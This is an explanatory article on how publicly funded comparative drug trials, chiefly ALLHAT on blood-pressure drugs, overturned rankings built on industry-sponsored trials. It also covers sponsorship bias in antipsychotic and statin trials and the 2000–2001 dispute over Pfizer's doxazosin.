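# Publicly funded drug comparisons that overturned industry rankings, and whether government AI testing can play the same role

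## How drug trials ranked treatments before public comparisons

A comparative, or head-to-head, trial randomly assigns patients to two or more active treatments and compares how they fare. In the 1990s and 2000s, governments paid for several large trials that compared heavily promoted new drugs with older, cheaper ones. The best known, ALLHAT on drugs for high blood pressure and CATIE on drugs for schizophrenia, each overturned a ranking that company trials and marketing had established. Since 2023, governments have also founded institutes to test artificial intelligence (AI) models, whose developers otherwise supply much of the evidence about their safety. The drug trials are a precedent for this work, with a long record of results, disputes and effects on practice.

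Drug companies supply most of the evidence about drugs. Industry pays for an estimated 70% of clinical trials, and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average (Oostrom, 2024, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*).

### What a new drug has to show

Until 1962 a manufacturer in the United States had to show only that a new drug was safe. Since then it has also had to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, that the drug works. The legal test is "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect its maker claims. The law sets no minimum size for that effect and does not specify the comparator, the treatment a trial tests the drug against.

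A trial can compare a new drug with a placebo, an older drug or a rival's drug, and the choice can change the result. Suppose that 30% of patients improve on a placebo, 45% on the new drug and 55% on an older one. The new drug does better than the placebo but worse than the older drug. A company that runs only the placebo trial can win approval, and no one has to compare the new drug with the older one.

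In its *Statement Regarding the Demonstrations of Effectiveness of Human Drug Products and Devices* (1995), the FDA denied claims by some manufacturers that, in practice, a new drug had to be more effective than existing ones or always had to be compared with them. For most drugs that treat serious illness or relieve symptoms, a trial against a placebo was the usual proof of effectiveness. The agency made an exception for diseases that kill or do irreversible harm, such as stroke and heart attack, and for dangerous contagious diseases, where a new drug had to be as effective as those already on the market. Even so, it had approved atovaquone for a pneumonia that affects people with AIDS because some patients could not tolerate the standard treatment, although atovaquone had done worse than that treatment in a broad population.

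Manufacturers can still choose from several kinds of control when they test a drug. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) lists as acceptable controls a placebo, a different dose of the same drug, no treatment, another active drug and, in some circumstances, patients from an earlier period.

Once its drug is approved, a company risks more than it is likely to gain by testing it against an older competitor. A loss would help its rivals, and a win over a drug that doctors already consider outdated might add little to sales. Sellers of the old drug have little reason to pay for a trial either, because its patent has usually expired, several firms make it cheaply, and none of them could recover the cost of proving that it is as good as the new one. Companies do run comparative trials, mainly after approval,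 but they can choose the ones they expect to win. Oostrom describes post-approval trials as partly a source of marketing material. She cites a trial of the painkiller Vioxx against an older drug, naproxen. The chief scientist at Merck, which made Vioxx, counted that trial among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

### How to read a trial's result

Before a trial starts, its designers should name a primary outcome, the one result that everyone will use to judge the trial. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a comparison of two identical drugs will show a "significant" difference about one time in 20 by chance. Researchers who measure 20 independent outcomes therefore have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one such difference, and without a primary outcome named in advance, they can build a paper around it.

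Drug trials can measure clinical outcomes, which matter to patients in themselves, or surrogate outcomes, which researchers use to predict clinical ones. For example, a drug might lower LDL cholesterol (the kind that clogs arteries) from 160 to 110 milligrams per decilitre, a surrogate result, or cut heart attacks from 50 to 40 per 1,000 patients, a clinical one. A few hundred patients and a few weeks may be enough to show the change in cholesterol. Showing the reduction in heart attacks takes thousands of patients and several years, and lower cholesterol does not guarantee it.

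Relative risk is the risk of an event in one group divided by the risk in the other. If 80 of 1,000 patients on a new drug have a heart attack and 100 of 1,000 on the old one do, the relative risk is 0.80. A value of 1 means no difference. The hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur over time, counting at each moment only the patients who have not yet had the event. Suppose that each year 10% of the still-healthy patients on one drug fall ill, and 20% of those on another. The hazard ratio is 0.5 throughout. The relative risk is also 0.5 after one year, but it rises to 0.89 after 20 years because most patients in both groups have fallen ill by then.

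Power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Suppose 10% of patients on an old drug have a heart attack within five years, and a new drug truly lowers this to 8%. A trial with 500 patients in each group has a power of only about 20%, so about four times out of five it will find no significant difference between the drugs. The trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to reach 80% power, which researchers commonly treat as the minimum.

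So a finding of no significant difference does not prove two drugs equal. Suppose that in the small trial exactly 50 of the 500 patients in each group have a heart attack. The relative risk is 1.00, but its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.69 to 1.45. Compared with the standard drug, the new one might reduce heart attacks by almost a third or increase them by 45%. A company with a drug weaker than the standard one could run such a trial and advertise the two as equivalent.

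To support a claim of rough equality, researchers have to show non-inferiority, meaning that one treatment is not worse than another by more than a margin they set in advance. If the margin for the relative risk is 1.10, the whole confidence interval has to lie below 1.10. The small trial's interval extends far above that. A trial with 1,000 heart attacks among 10,000 patients in each group gives an interval from 0.92 to 1.09, which meets the margin. Even then, as the FDA warns in its 2026 draft, the finding could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did in that trial, because it depends on an assumption about how well the comparator performs.

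### The same drugs, different winners

By the early 2000s, the makers of second-generation antipsychotics, schizophrenia drugs marketed mainly from the 1990s, were testing them against one another, and trials of the same two drugs kept reaching opposite conclusions. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined whether funding could explain this. The researchers collected 42 reports of such trials, 33 of them company-funded. They then took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", hid the doses, and had two physicians score which drug had come out ahead. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30. The proportion was about the same among peer-reviewed publications (19 of 21).

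Two of the researchers also read the reports in full, this time knowing the sponsor, and looked for choices that might have helped its drug. None of the choices they describe requires falsifying data.

The clearest example is the dose given to the rival drug. Studies in the mid-1990s had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day. Higher doses make movement disorders more likely without improving efficacy. Some trials nevertheless allowed up to 12 mg, while risperidone's own maker used ranges such as 2 to 6 mg. Heres and colleagues acknowledge that the earliest trials were probably designed before the best dose was known. Too low a dose also puts a rival at a disadvantage. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which ruled out the most effective dose of 20 mg. In others, patients on clozapine received less than 400 mg a day on average, although 600 or even 900 mg had proved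 effective in patients whom other drugs had not helped.

A short trial can favor a drug that reaches its full dose quickly. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone or clozapine in steps, whereas olanzapine needs no build-up. In a trial of a few weeks, patients on the slower drug spend much of the time below a full dose, and a lead that would have disappeared by the sixth month is recorded as the final result. A short trial also ends before slow harms appear. In some longer trials, the investigators dropped the patients who had not responded after an acute phase of up to eight weeks and followed only the rest for up to a year, so the later averages came from patients who had done better than the original group.

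The choice of patients can matter as much. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some newer drugs were compared with it, and reports seldom made clear whether the investigators had excluded people who had already taken it without success. If such people made up 20% of recruits, about 20% of the risperidone group would probably not respond to the drug.

A sponsor can also pick an outcome on which its drug is almost certain to do well. Heres and colleagues question trials of weight gain in which the sponsor's drug has little effect on weight and the comparator is already well known to increase it. Sponsors can also set a lenient margin for non-inferiority. Heres and colleagues found two reports that set the threshold at just over 60% of the comparator's effect. If the comparator lowered a symptom score by 20 points, a drug that might lower it by little more than 12 would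 have counted as no worse.

The write-up of a trial can also favour one drug. When patients drop out, researchers can analyse only those who stayed, or count each dropout's last score as their final one, and then feature whichever method yields a significant difference. *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, a letter replying to Heres and colleagues, gives two examples of selective abstracts. In a trial sponsored by olanzapine's maker, olanzapine and risperidone did not differ on 21 of 25 measures of efficacy, but the abstract emphasised olanzapine's greater efficacy. In a trial sponsored by risperidone's maker, the two drugs did not differ on 33 of 37 measures, including the primary outcomes, but the abstract emphasised risperidone's greater efficacy.

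Heres and colleagues called most of these biases subtle, conceded that they could not prove any had changed a result, and did not accuse the companies of setting out to mislead. Oostrom's later work gives some reason for that caution, because it points to a simpler mechanism, in which a company runs a fair trial and does not publish it. She compared trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against each other but had different funders. Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, was more effective than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Across her sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Differences in dose, length, enrolment and type of patient did not explain the gap. Selective publication could account for most of it, since the gap narrowed when she added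 unpublished trials. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Oostrom could test only the design features she observed, so others may explain some of the remaining gap.

### Statins, and the record across medicine

Statins, which lower cholesterol, allow a similar test in a different market, since several companies sold competing versions. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) covers 192 randomised trials from 1999 to 2005 that compared a statin with another statin or with a different kind of drug. Industry funded 95 of them, and 70 disclosed no funder. Two coders, one of whom did not know who had funded the trials, recorded whether each trial's results and conclusions favoured the "test" drug. When both drugs were statins,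 the test drug was the newer one.

Bero and colleagues found no clear difference between industry trials and all the others, but among the 95 industry trials, the results differed depending on which company had paid. When the maker of the test drug had paid, the odds of a result in that drug's favour were 20 times as high (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 93), and the odds of a favourable conclusion were 35 times as high (7.1 to 168). These odds ratios are larger than the corresponding relative risks would be. If one set of trials favours a drug 80% of the time and another 20%, the relative risk is 4 and the odds ratio is 16. The intervals are also very wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is not in much doubt. Bero and colleagues also noted that 189 of the 192 trials had measured only surrogate outcomes, so almost none could show which statin prevented more heart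 attacks.

The meaning of the statin finding is open to dispute. Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, pooled the statin trials in a network meta-analysis, a method that combines direct comparisons with indirect ones through a shared comparator. Industry and non-industry trials differed by an average of only 1.77 mg/dL in the change in LDL cholesterol, with an interval from −11.12 to 7.66. They attributed the earlier discrepancies to real differences between statins at particular doses. Both studies can be right, because Bero and colleagues counted which drug won, while Naci and colleagues measured how far a given drug at a given dose lowered cholesterol. A company that tests a strong dose of its own statin against a weak dose of a rival's can report accurate numbers and still win. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 statin trials in which almost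 all compared unequal doses.

Contradictory abstracts do not show that the antipsychotics are interchangeable. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that olanzapine outperformed risperidone, quetiapine and two other drugs.

The widest survey is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers on drug and device studies, last updated in 2017. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results more often than other studies (relative risk 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions more often (relative risk 1.34, 1.19 to 1.51). Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference, and the industry studies did better on blinding.

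A trial can pass the standard checks, which cover things like how researchers assigned patients, concealed the treatments and followed people up, and still give the rival drug at the wrong dose. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, argues that companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most of the trials they fund, and so control the choice of comparator, dose, population and duration. Part of Cochrane's figure may arise because companies back drugs that work, as critics sometimes argue. Oostrom's comparison carries more weight because it looks at identical drugs under different funders.

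Independent trials were too small to fill the gap. In the survey by Heres and colleagues, the nine antipsychotic trials without company funding enrolled between nine and 113 patients per group. A trial needs nearly 400 per group for 80% power to distinguish a 60% response rate from a 50% one. Heres and colleagues thought public money was unlikely ever to cover all the open questions. They preferred to improve company trials, for instance by asking the rival manufacturer to propose the dose of its own drug and by having regulators review the protocol before the first patient enrolled.

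## ALLHAT tests four blood-pressure drugs, 1994–2002

The US government did pay for an adequately sized comparative trial of drugs for high blood pressure, or hypertension. The Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT) ran from 1994 to 2002 and enrolled 42,418 people. Its sponsor was the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. About 50 to 60 million Americans had hypertension, and treating it and its complications cost an estimated $37 billion a year, including $15.5 billion for drugs.

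### The shift away from diuretics

Doctors had long treated hypertension with thiazide-type diuretics, which make the body excrete salt and water, and with beta-blockers, which slow the heart. Early trials, mostly of these drugs, had shown that lowering blood pressure prevents illness and death. Companies then introduced newer classes, including calcium channel blockers, which relax artery walls; ACE inhibitors, which block production of a hormone that narrows arteries; and alpha-blockers, which block nerve signals that narrow them.

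Between 1982 and 1992, diuretics fell from 56% to 27% of US prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. Furberg, Wright, Davis and colleagues (2002) estimated in *Major Outcomes in High-Risk Hypertensive Patients Randomized to Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitor*, the main report of ALLHAT's results, that this shift added $3.1 billion to drug spending.

The FDA had approved the newer drugs because they lowered blood pressure, a surrogate outcome. During the 1990s, large placebo-controlled trials showed that ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers also prevented cardiovascular events such as heart attacks and strokes. Those trials could not show whether the newer drugs prevented more events than a diuretic would have.

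Many doctors expected the newer drugs to work better than diuretics. Vidt (2003), an ALLHAT investigator, explains why in *Diuretics are still the preferred initial drugs for high blood pressure*. Diuretics raise cholesterol and blood sugar, which in theory should make coronary artery disease more likely, and calcium channel blockers do neither. ACE inhibitors had helped patients with heart failure and patients who had survived a heart attack, so they seemed likely to prevent heart failure and heart attacks too. Each argument relied on a surrogate measure, such as cholesterol, or on results from a different group of patients.

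The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) later argued that probably only the NIH would have run a trial like ALLHAT, because the newer drugs were already established treatments for high blood pressure.

### Who took part and what they took

The investigators recruited patients at 623 centres in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands between February 1994 and January 1998. Patients had to be at least 55 and have hypertension plus at least one other risk factor for coronary heart disease, such as smoking, type 2 diabetes or an earlier heart attack or stroke. The trial excluded people with a history of treated heart failure. Participants' average age was 67, and 47% were women, 35% were black and 36% had diabetes. About 90% were already taking blood-pressure drugs, which they stopped when they began the trial drug.

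(An early report on the trial counted 42,448 people at 625 centres. The investigators later removed two centres that had kept poor records of patients' informed consent.)

| Drug | Class | Daily dose | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorthalidone | Thiazide-type diuretic | 12.5 to 25 mg | 15,255 |
| Amlodipine | Calcium channel blocker | 2.5 to 10 mg | 9,048 |
| Lisinopril | ACE inhibitor | 10 to 40 mg | 9,054 |
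| Doxazosin | Alpha-blocker | 2 to 8 mg | 9,061 |

A computer assigned patients at random, with 17 receiving chlorthalidone for every 10 on each newer drug. The chlorthalidone group was larger because it was compared with all three newer drugs. The statistical uncertainty of each comparison depends roughly on 1/*c* + 1/*n*, where *c* is the number of patients on chlorthalidone and *n* the number on the newer drug. For a fixed total of *c* + 3*n* patients, this sum is smallest when *c* is √3, or about 1.73, times *n*. With four equal groups, the investigators would have needed about 3,000 more patients for the same precision.

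The trial was double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. All four drugs came in identical capsules. Doctors started each patient on the lowest dose and raised it in two steps if blood pressure stayed above the target. Chlorthalidone, the diuretic, had only two doses, so its first increase was a sham that kept the patient on 12.5 mg. Otherwise, the number of steps would have revealed who was taking it.

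Doctors aimed for a blood pressure below 140/90 mm Hg, where the first number is the pressure as the heart beats (systolic) and the second is the pressure between beats (diastolic). If the highest dose of the trial drug did not reach the target, the doctor could add atenolol (a beta-blocker), clonidine or reserpine, and then hydralazine as a third drug. These additions were not blinded.

In ordinary practice, doctors often added a diuretic or a calcium channel blocker to an ACE inhibitor, but ALLHAT was comparing those drugs, so its protocol steered doctors towards other additions. It allowed low doses of the tested classes where a patient needed them. Furberg and colleagues conceded that this restriction made the lisinopril group's treatment somewhat artificial and might have contributed to its higher blood pressure.

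ALLHAT had no beta-blocker group. According to Vidt, adding one would have required another 10,000 patients.

More than 10,000 participants with moderately high cholesterol also entered a second, unblinded trial, which compared the statin pravastatin with usual care and found no significant difference in deaths. NHLBI's *Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT)*, the institute's own account, attributes this to changes in usual care during the eight years. Doctors prescribed cholesterol-lowering drugs to about 30% of the comparison group, so the trial no longer compared a statin with no statin.

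### What the investigators counted

The primary outcome was death from coronary heart disease or a non-fatal heart attack, whichever came first. The investigators also named four main secondary outcomes in advance:

- death from any cause
- stroke
- combined coronary heart disease, which added hospital treatment for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) and procedures to reopen or bypass blocked coronary arteries
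- combined cardiovascular disease, which further added stroke, other treated angina, heart failure and disease of the arteries supplying the limbs

Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, was one component of a secondary outcome. The investigators had planned to examine each component separately.

ALLHAT was designed to have 83% power to detect a 16% reduction in the primary outcome with each newer drug compared with chlorthalidone. Because the trial made three comparisons, the investigators set the significance threshold at 0.0178 rather than the usual 0.05.

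To keep such a large trial affordable, the investigators relied on diagnoses by the doctors at each centre, supported by death certificates and hospital discharge summaries. They also searched government databases for deaths and hospital stays that the centres had missed. A committee re-examined a sample of cases in more detail and agreed with the doctors on 90% of the primary outcomes, 84% of the strokes and 85% of the hospital stays for heart failure. The rates of agreement were similar in every group, as one would expect if doctors did not know which drug a patient was taking. Errors that are spread evenly across the groups make a difference between drugs harder to detect but do not favour one drug.

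The analysis counted each patient under the drug the computer had assigned, even if they later stopped taking it. This method, called intention-to-treat, keeps the groups as comparable as they were at the start. It also tends to shrink any true difference, since some patients end up on another group's drug. After five years, about 80% of patients in the chlorthalidone and amlodipine groups were still taking a drug of the class they had started on, compared with 73% in the lisinopril group.

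### Who paid, and how much

NHLBI paid for ALLHAT under a government contract, and its staff helped collect, analyse and interpret the data and took part in the decision to publish. Pfizer supplied amlodipine and doxazosin, which it sold as Norvasc and Cardura. AstraZeneca supplied lisinopril and atenolol, and Bristol-Myers Squibb supplied pravastatin. Pfizer also gave money, but Furberg and colleagues do not state how much.

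The abstract of a commentary, *A new era in hypertension research*, lists independent sponsorship among ALLHAT's strengths. But 11 of the 13 members of the steering committee disclosed that they had consulted for Pfizer, received payments or grants from it, or owned its stock. Many had similar links to several of its competitors. Pfizer stood to gain or lose more from the result than any other supplier because it made two of the three newer drugs. Both were worse than the diuretic at preventing heart failure, which is some reassurance that neither the money nor the links biased the trial in Pfizer's favour.

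ALLHAT's total cost is uncertain, with reported figures ranging from $100 million to $130 million. KFF Health News' *Use of Low-Cost Diuretics To Treat High Blood Pressure Did Not Increase* repeats the $130 million figure from the *New York Times*, while *Cheaper Is Better For Blood Pressure Control*, from the consumer health column The People's Pharmacy, gives $120 million. NHLBI's account of the trial gives no cost. Even at $130 million, the trial cost about $3,100 per participant and about 4% of what Furberg and colleagues estimated the shift away from diuretics had added to the nation's drug bill.

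### The doxazosin group stops early

A data and safety monitoring board reviewed the results so far twice a year. Its members, unlike the doctors and patients, knew which drug each group was taking, and they could recommend ending any part of the trial. After two independent reviews in January 2000, the director of NHLBI accepted a recommendation to stop the doxazosin group about two years early. The other three groups continued.

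*Major Cardiovascular Events in Hypertensive Patients Randomized to Doxazosin vs Chlorthalidone* (ALLHAT Collaborative Research Group, 2000) presented the evidence that April. After a median of 3.3 years, the two drugs did not differ significantly on the primary outcome (relative risk 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.17) or in deaths from any cause (1.03, 0.90 to 1.15). But the doxazosin group had twice the risk of heart failure, with a four-year rate of 8.13% against 4.45% on chlorthalidone (relative risk 2.04, 1.79 to 2.32). Combined cardiovascular disease was 25% more frequent on doxazosin, at 25.45% against 21.76% (1.25, 1.17 to 1.33), and strokes were 19% more frequent (1.19, 1.01 to 1.40).

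About 37 more patients per 1,000 developed heart failure within four years on doxazosin than on chlorthalidone. The excess in combined cardiovascular disease was also about 37 per 1,000, so heart failure probably accounted for most of it.

The board also had to consider whether doxazosin might still prove better than chlorthalidone on the primary outcome. About 61% of the coronary events expected in the chlorthalidone group had already happened by then. The investigators calculated that, even if doxazosin cut the risk by 16% for the rest of the trial, there was only a 1% chance of finding a significant benefit at the end. Patients on doxazosin were therefore running a higher risk of heart failure in a trial that was almost certain not to show a compensating reduction in heart attacks.

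Doxazosin lowered systolic pressure less than chlorthalidone did, leaving it 2 to 3 mm Hg higher, although diastolic pressure was the same in both groups. That gap could explain much of the excess in strokes and angina. Judging from earlier trials, the investigators estimated that a gap of 3 mm Hg might raise the risk of heart failure by 10% to 20%, but the risk had doubled, and they did not know why.

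Doxazosin looked better on other surrogates. After four years, average cholesterol was 188 mg/dL in its group and 196 in the chlorthalidone group, and average blood sugar was 118 mg/dL against 124. A doctor who chose between the drugs on these measurements would have picked doxazosin, which had the higher rate of heart failure.

Earlier trials of diuretics against alpha-blockers had been too small to detect even a doubling of heart failure. ALLHAT had no placebo group, so it could not show whether doxazosin was better or worse than no treatment. The investigators also warned that the exact figures should be interpreted cautiously, because stopping a trial early can distort its estimates. But the confidence interval for heart failure is so far above 1 that early stopping leaves more doubt about the size of the difference than about its existence.

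### The results for the other three drugs

The rest of the trial ended in March 2002, after an average of 4.9 years of follow-up, and Furberg and colleagues reported the results that December. The table gives the percentage of patients who had each outcome within six years and the relative risk for each newer drug compared with chlorthalidone. A relative risk above 1 means the newer drug did worse.

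| Outcome | Chlorthalidone | Amlodipine | Lisinopril | Relative risk, amlodipine (95% interval) | Relative risk, lisinopril (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: coronary death or heart attack | 11.5% | 11.3% | 11.4% | 0.98 (0.90–1.07) | 0.99 (0.91–1.08) |
| Death from any cause | 17.3% | 16.8% | 17.2% | 0.96 (0.89–1.02) | 1.00 (0.94–1.08) |
| Stroke | 5.6% | 5.4% | 6.3% | 0.93 (0.82–1.06) | 1.15 (1.02–1.30) |
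| Heart failure | 7.7% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 1.38 (1.25–1.52) | 1.19 (1.07–1.31) |
| Combined cardiovascular disease | 30.9% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.04 (0.99–1.09) | 1.10 (1.05–1.16) |

The three drugs had almost the same results on the primary outcome. This finding rests on 2,956 coronary deaths and heart attacks, nearly twice the combined number of coronary events in five earlier trials that compared calcium channel blockers with older drugs. ALLHAT was not a non-inferiority trial with a margin fixed in advance, but both confidence intervals are narrow enough to exclude the 16% reduction (a relative risk of 0.84) that the trial was designed to detect. The interval for amlodipine runs from about 12 fewer to 8 more coronary deaths and heart attacks per 1,000 patients over six years.

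The clearest difference was in heart failure. Of every 1,000 patients who started on chlorthalidone, about 77 developed heart failure within six years. Of every 1,000 who started on amlodipine, about 102 did. That is 25 extra cases per 1,000, or one for every 40 people treated with amlodipine instead of the diuretic. Lisinopril's rate of 87 per 1,000 means 10 extra cases, or one for every 100 people. (Dividing 10.2% by 7.7% gives 1.32 and not the published 1.38, because the published figure draws on the whole follow-up and not only the six-year rates.)

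ALLHAT's patients were older and at high risk. If only 20 of every 1,000 people in a healthier group developed heart failure on chlorthalidone, a relative risk of 1.38 would add about eight cases per 1,000.

The rate of heart failure that was fatal or required a hospital stay was 8.4% on amlodipine and 6.5% on chlorthalidone (relative risk 1.35, 1.21 to 1.50). The rate on lisinopril was 6.9%, not significantly different from chlorthalidone (1.10, 0.98 to 1.23), so much of the extra heart failure on lisinopril was milder and treated outside hospital. Deaths from heart failure did not differ significantly between the groups.

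The evidence that lisinopril did worse is stronger for combined cardiovascular disease than for stroke. Its excess of combined cardiovascular disease, 24 cases per 1,000, has a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. The p-value for stroke is 0.02, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but slightly above the trial's own threshold of 0.0178. At that stricter threshold, the confidence interval for the relative risk of stroke runs from just under 1.00 to about 1.33, so it includes the possibility of no difference.

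The stroke result also varied by race. Among black patients, lisinopril carried a 40% higher risk of stroke than chlorthalidone (relative risk 1.40, 1.17 to 1.68). Among all other patients, the risk was the same on both drugs (1.00, 0.85 to 1.17). The investigators had planned this comparison in advance. Average systolic pressure was also higher on lisinopril than on chlorthalidone, by 2 mm Hg overall and 4 mm Hg among black patients. Earlier studies had also found that ACE inhibitors lower blood pressure less in black patients.

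Blood pressure explains only part of lisinopril's shortfall. Furberg and colleagues estimated from other studies that a gap of 2 to 3 mm Hg would produce 6% to 12% more strokes, close to the 15% observed overall. Among black patients they expected 13% to 16% more and observed 40%. Adjusting for each patient's measured blood pressure made little difference, although readings taken a few times a year capture a person's usual pressure imprecisely. The explanation is weaker still for amlodipine, because after five years patients taking it had systolic pressure less than 1 mm Hg higher than those taking chlorthalidone, and slightly lower diastolic pressure.

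### What the trial overturned

ALLHAT contradicted the belief that newer blood-pressure drugs protected the heart better than diuretics. Compared with the diuretic chlorthalidone, none of the three newer drugs (amlodipine, lisinopril and doxazosin) reduced coronary deaths and heart attacks, or deaths overall. All three were worse for heart failure, and lisinopril and doxazosin were also worse for combined cardiovascular disease. Lisinopril was probably worse for stroke in black patients. Patients on doxazosin also had more strokes, though that difference was less certain.

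The diuretic did not beat the newer drugs on the primary outcome either. But Furberg and colleagues recommended that doctors prescribe thiazide-type diuretics first, because they prevented one or more major forms of cardiovascular disease better than the alternatives and cost less. The recommendation therefore rests on secondary outcomes and price. The evidence for heart failure is strong even though it was a secondary outcome, because the difference was large, appeared against all three newer drugs, and matched earlier trials in which diuretics roughly halved heart failure compared with a placebo.

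The results did not show that ACE inhibitors or calcium channel blockers are ineffective. Both had beaten a placebo, and the ALLHAT patients who took them had heart attacks at about the same rate as those on the diuretic. Some earlier studies had suggested that calcium channel blockers increased cancer, bleeding in the gut and deaths, but ALLHAT found no such increase with amlodipine.

Chlorthalidone, the diuretic in ALLHAT, caused side effects that in theory would harm the heart, but they did not lead to more cardiovascular events or deaths during the trial. Among patients without diabetes at the start, 11.6% of those tested in the chlorthalidone group had blood sugar in the diabetic range after four years, against 9.8% on amlodipine and 8.1% on lisinopril. Low potassium affected 8.5% of patients on chlorthalidone, 1.9% on amlodipine and 0.8% on lisinopril. Cholesterol was about 2 mg/dL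 higher on chlorthalidone than on the other two drugs. The American College of Cardiology's *Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial*, a summary for doctors, cautions that four years may be too short for the full effects of raised blood sugar to appear.

Lisinopril had a rare but dangerous side effect, angioedema, a sudden swelling that can block the airway. It affected 38 of 9,054 patients on lisinopril and 8 of 15,255 on chlorthalidone. One patient, in the lisinopril group, died of it.

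Vidt quotes 2002 prices of $15.95 for 100 tablets of generic chlorthalidone, about $100 for either of two brands of lisinopril, and $145.13 for Norvasc. At one tablet a day, that comes to about $58 a year for chlorthalidone and $530 for Norvasc. He expected savings to be smaller than these prices imply, because many patients need more than one drug. After five years, about 40% of ALLHAT's patients were taking at least one of the trial's add-on drugs.

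Furberg and colleagues extended their conclusion from chlorthalidone to thiazide-type diuretics in general, and from amlodipine and lisinopril to the classes they belong to. This was an inference, since ALLHAT had tested only one drug from each class. ALLHAT also left out angiotensin-receptor blockers, a newer class that doctors had little experience with when the trial began.

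## The dispute over ALLHAT and its effect on prescribing, 2000–2023

ALLHAT's doxazosin findings came out in early 2000, and its findings on amlodipine and lisinopril followed in December 2002. Pfizer made both doxazosin and amlodipine, so it had to respond to both sets of results.

### Pfizer's response to the doxazosin result

Pfizer launched doxazosin in the United States as Cardura around 1990, with about 800 sales representatives promoting it, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. One selling point was a "favorable lipid profile", meaning a good effect on cholesterol. ALLHAT confirmed that effect, but patients taking doxazosin developed heart failure twice as often as those taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

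In 2000 NHLBI published the main figures in an alert to doctors. The American College of Cardiology advised its members to stop prescribing Cardura (doxazosin) for high blood pressure or to reassess its use. In *Doxazosin and the ALLHAT study* (2001), New Zealand's drug regulator, Medsafe, suggested avoiding alpha-blockers for hypertension where an alternative was available.

Neither the FDA nor Pfizer issued a warning. A Pfizer spokeswoman told the Associated Press that the company had taken no action because the FDA had not required any (News On 6, 2001).

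In June 2000, patients who had taken Cardura filed a class action against Pfizer. The judge told them to seek relief from the FDA, and in January 2001 their lawyers sent the agency a citizen's petition, a formal request that anyone can make. They asked the FDA to make Pfizer notify every Cardura patient, to issue a press release, and to require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. They attached internal documents and staff testimony from Pfizer.

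Wolfe and Sasich of the consumer group Public Citizen told the FDA in *Testimony on Petition to Relabel Doxazosin (Cardura)* that Pfizer had scripted its representatives' answers to questions about ALLHAT, with different answers for different medical specialities. They also cited a deposition indicating that representatives did not bring up the trial themselves. Cardura was one of the drugs Pfizer called its "Magnificent 7".

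The journalist Jeanne Lenzer later described a further tactic in "Spin doctors soft pedal data on antihypertensives" (*BMJ*, 2003; also summarized by Rampton), in which key doctors went on a sightseeing trip while others at an American College of Cardiology conference heard about the trial. Lenzer also found that Cardura's sales had hardly suffered in 2000.

The documents came out of a lawsuit, and the people who publicised them wanted the drug's label changed. They are good evidence that Pfizer tried to limit attention to the result, but they don't show how many doctors would have switched their patients if the company had been more forthcoming.

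### The FDA hearing of May 2001

An FDA advisory committee of outside experts considered the petition on 24 May 2001. After an earlier lawsuit by Public Citizen, the FDA had agreed to publish such committees' papers at least 24 hours in advance. This time it posted them on 15 May (Public Citizen, *After Being Pressured, FDA Posts Committee Materials on Web*, 2001), so anyone could read Pfizer's documents before the hearing.

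Lawrence Krakoff of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine told the committee that many doctors did not know about the risk, and he also argued for warning them in *Comments on ALLHAT and doxazosin*. Franz Messerli, a former adviser to the FDA, said that drug firms had led doctors to think Cardura was especially good at preventing heart disease. Wolfe and Sasich asked for measures beyond those in the petition, including a leaflet for pharmacists to hand out with every prescription and the same boxed warning on all alpha-blockers. They argued that warnings on labels often fail. After the FDA warned about the heartburn drug cisapride in 1998, the share of its users at one site who should not have been taking it fell only from 60% to 58%.

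Some of the claims against Cardura were wrong. According to the Associated Press, witnesses said that ALLHAT had linked the drug to twice the number of strokes. The trial had found 19% more strokes and twice as much heart failure.

Tricia Walmsley, a medical director at Pfizer, asked the committee not to change doxazosin's label. She said that more than a decade of the company's own studies showed the drug to be safe and effective, and that there was no evidence it caused heart failure, heart attacks or strokes. She also pointed out that ALLHAT had recruited people at high risk of heart failure and compared doxazosin with a drug that removes fluid. For patients at low risk, she said, doxazosin could be very useful.

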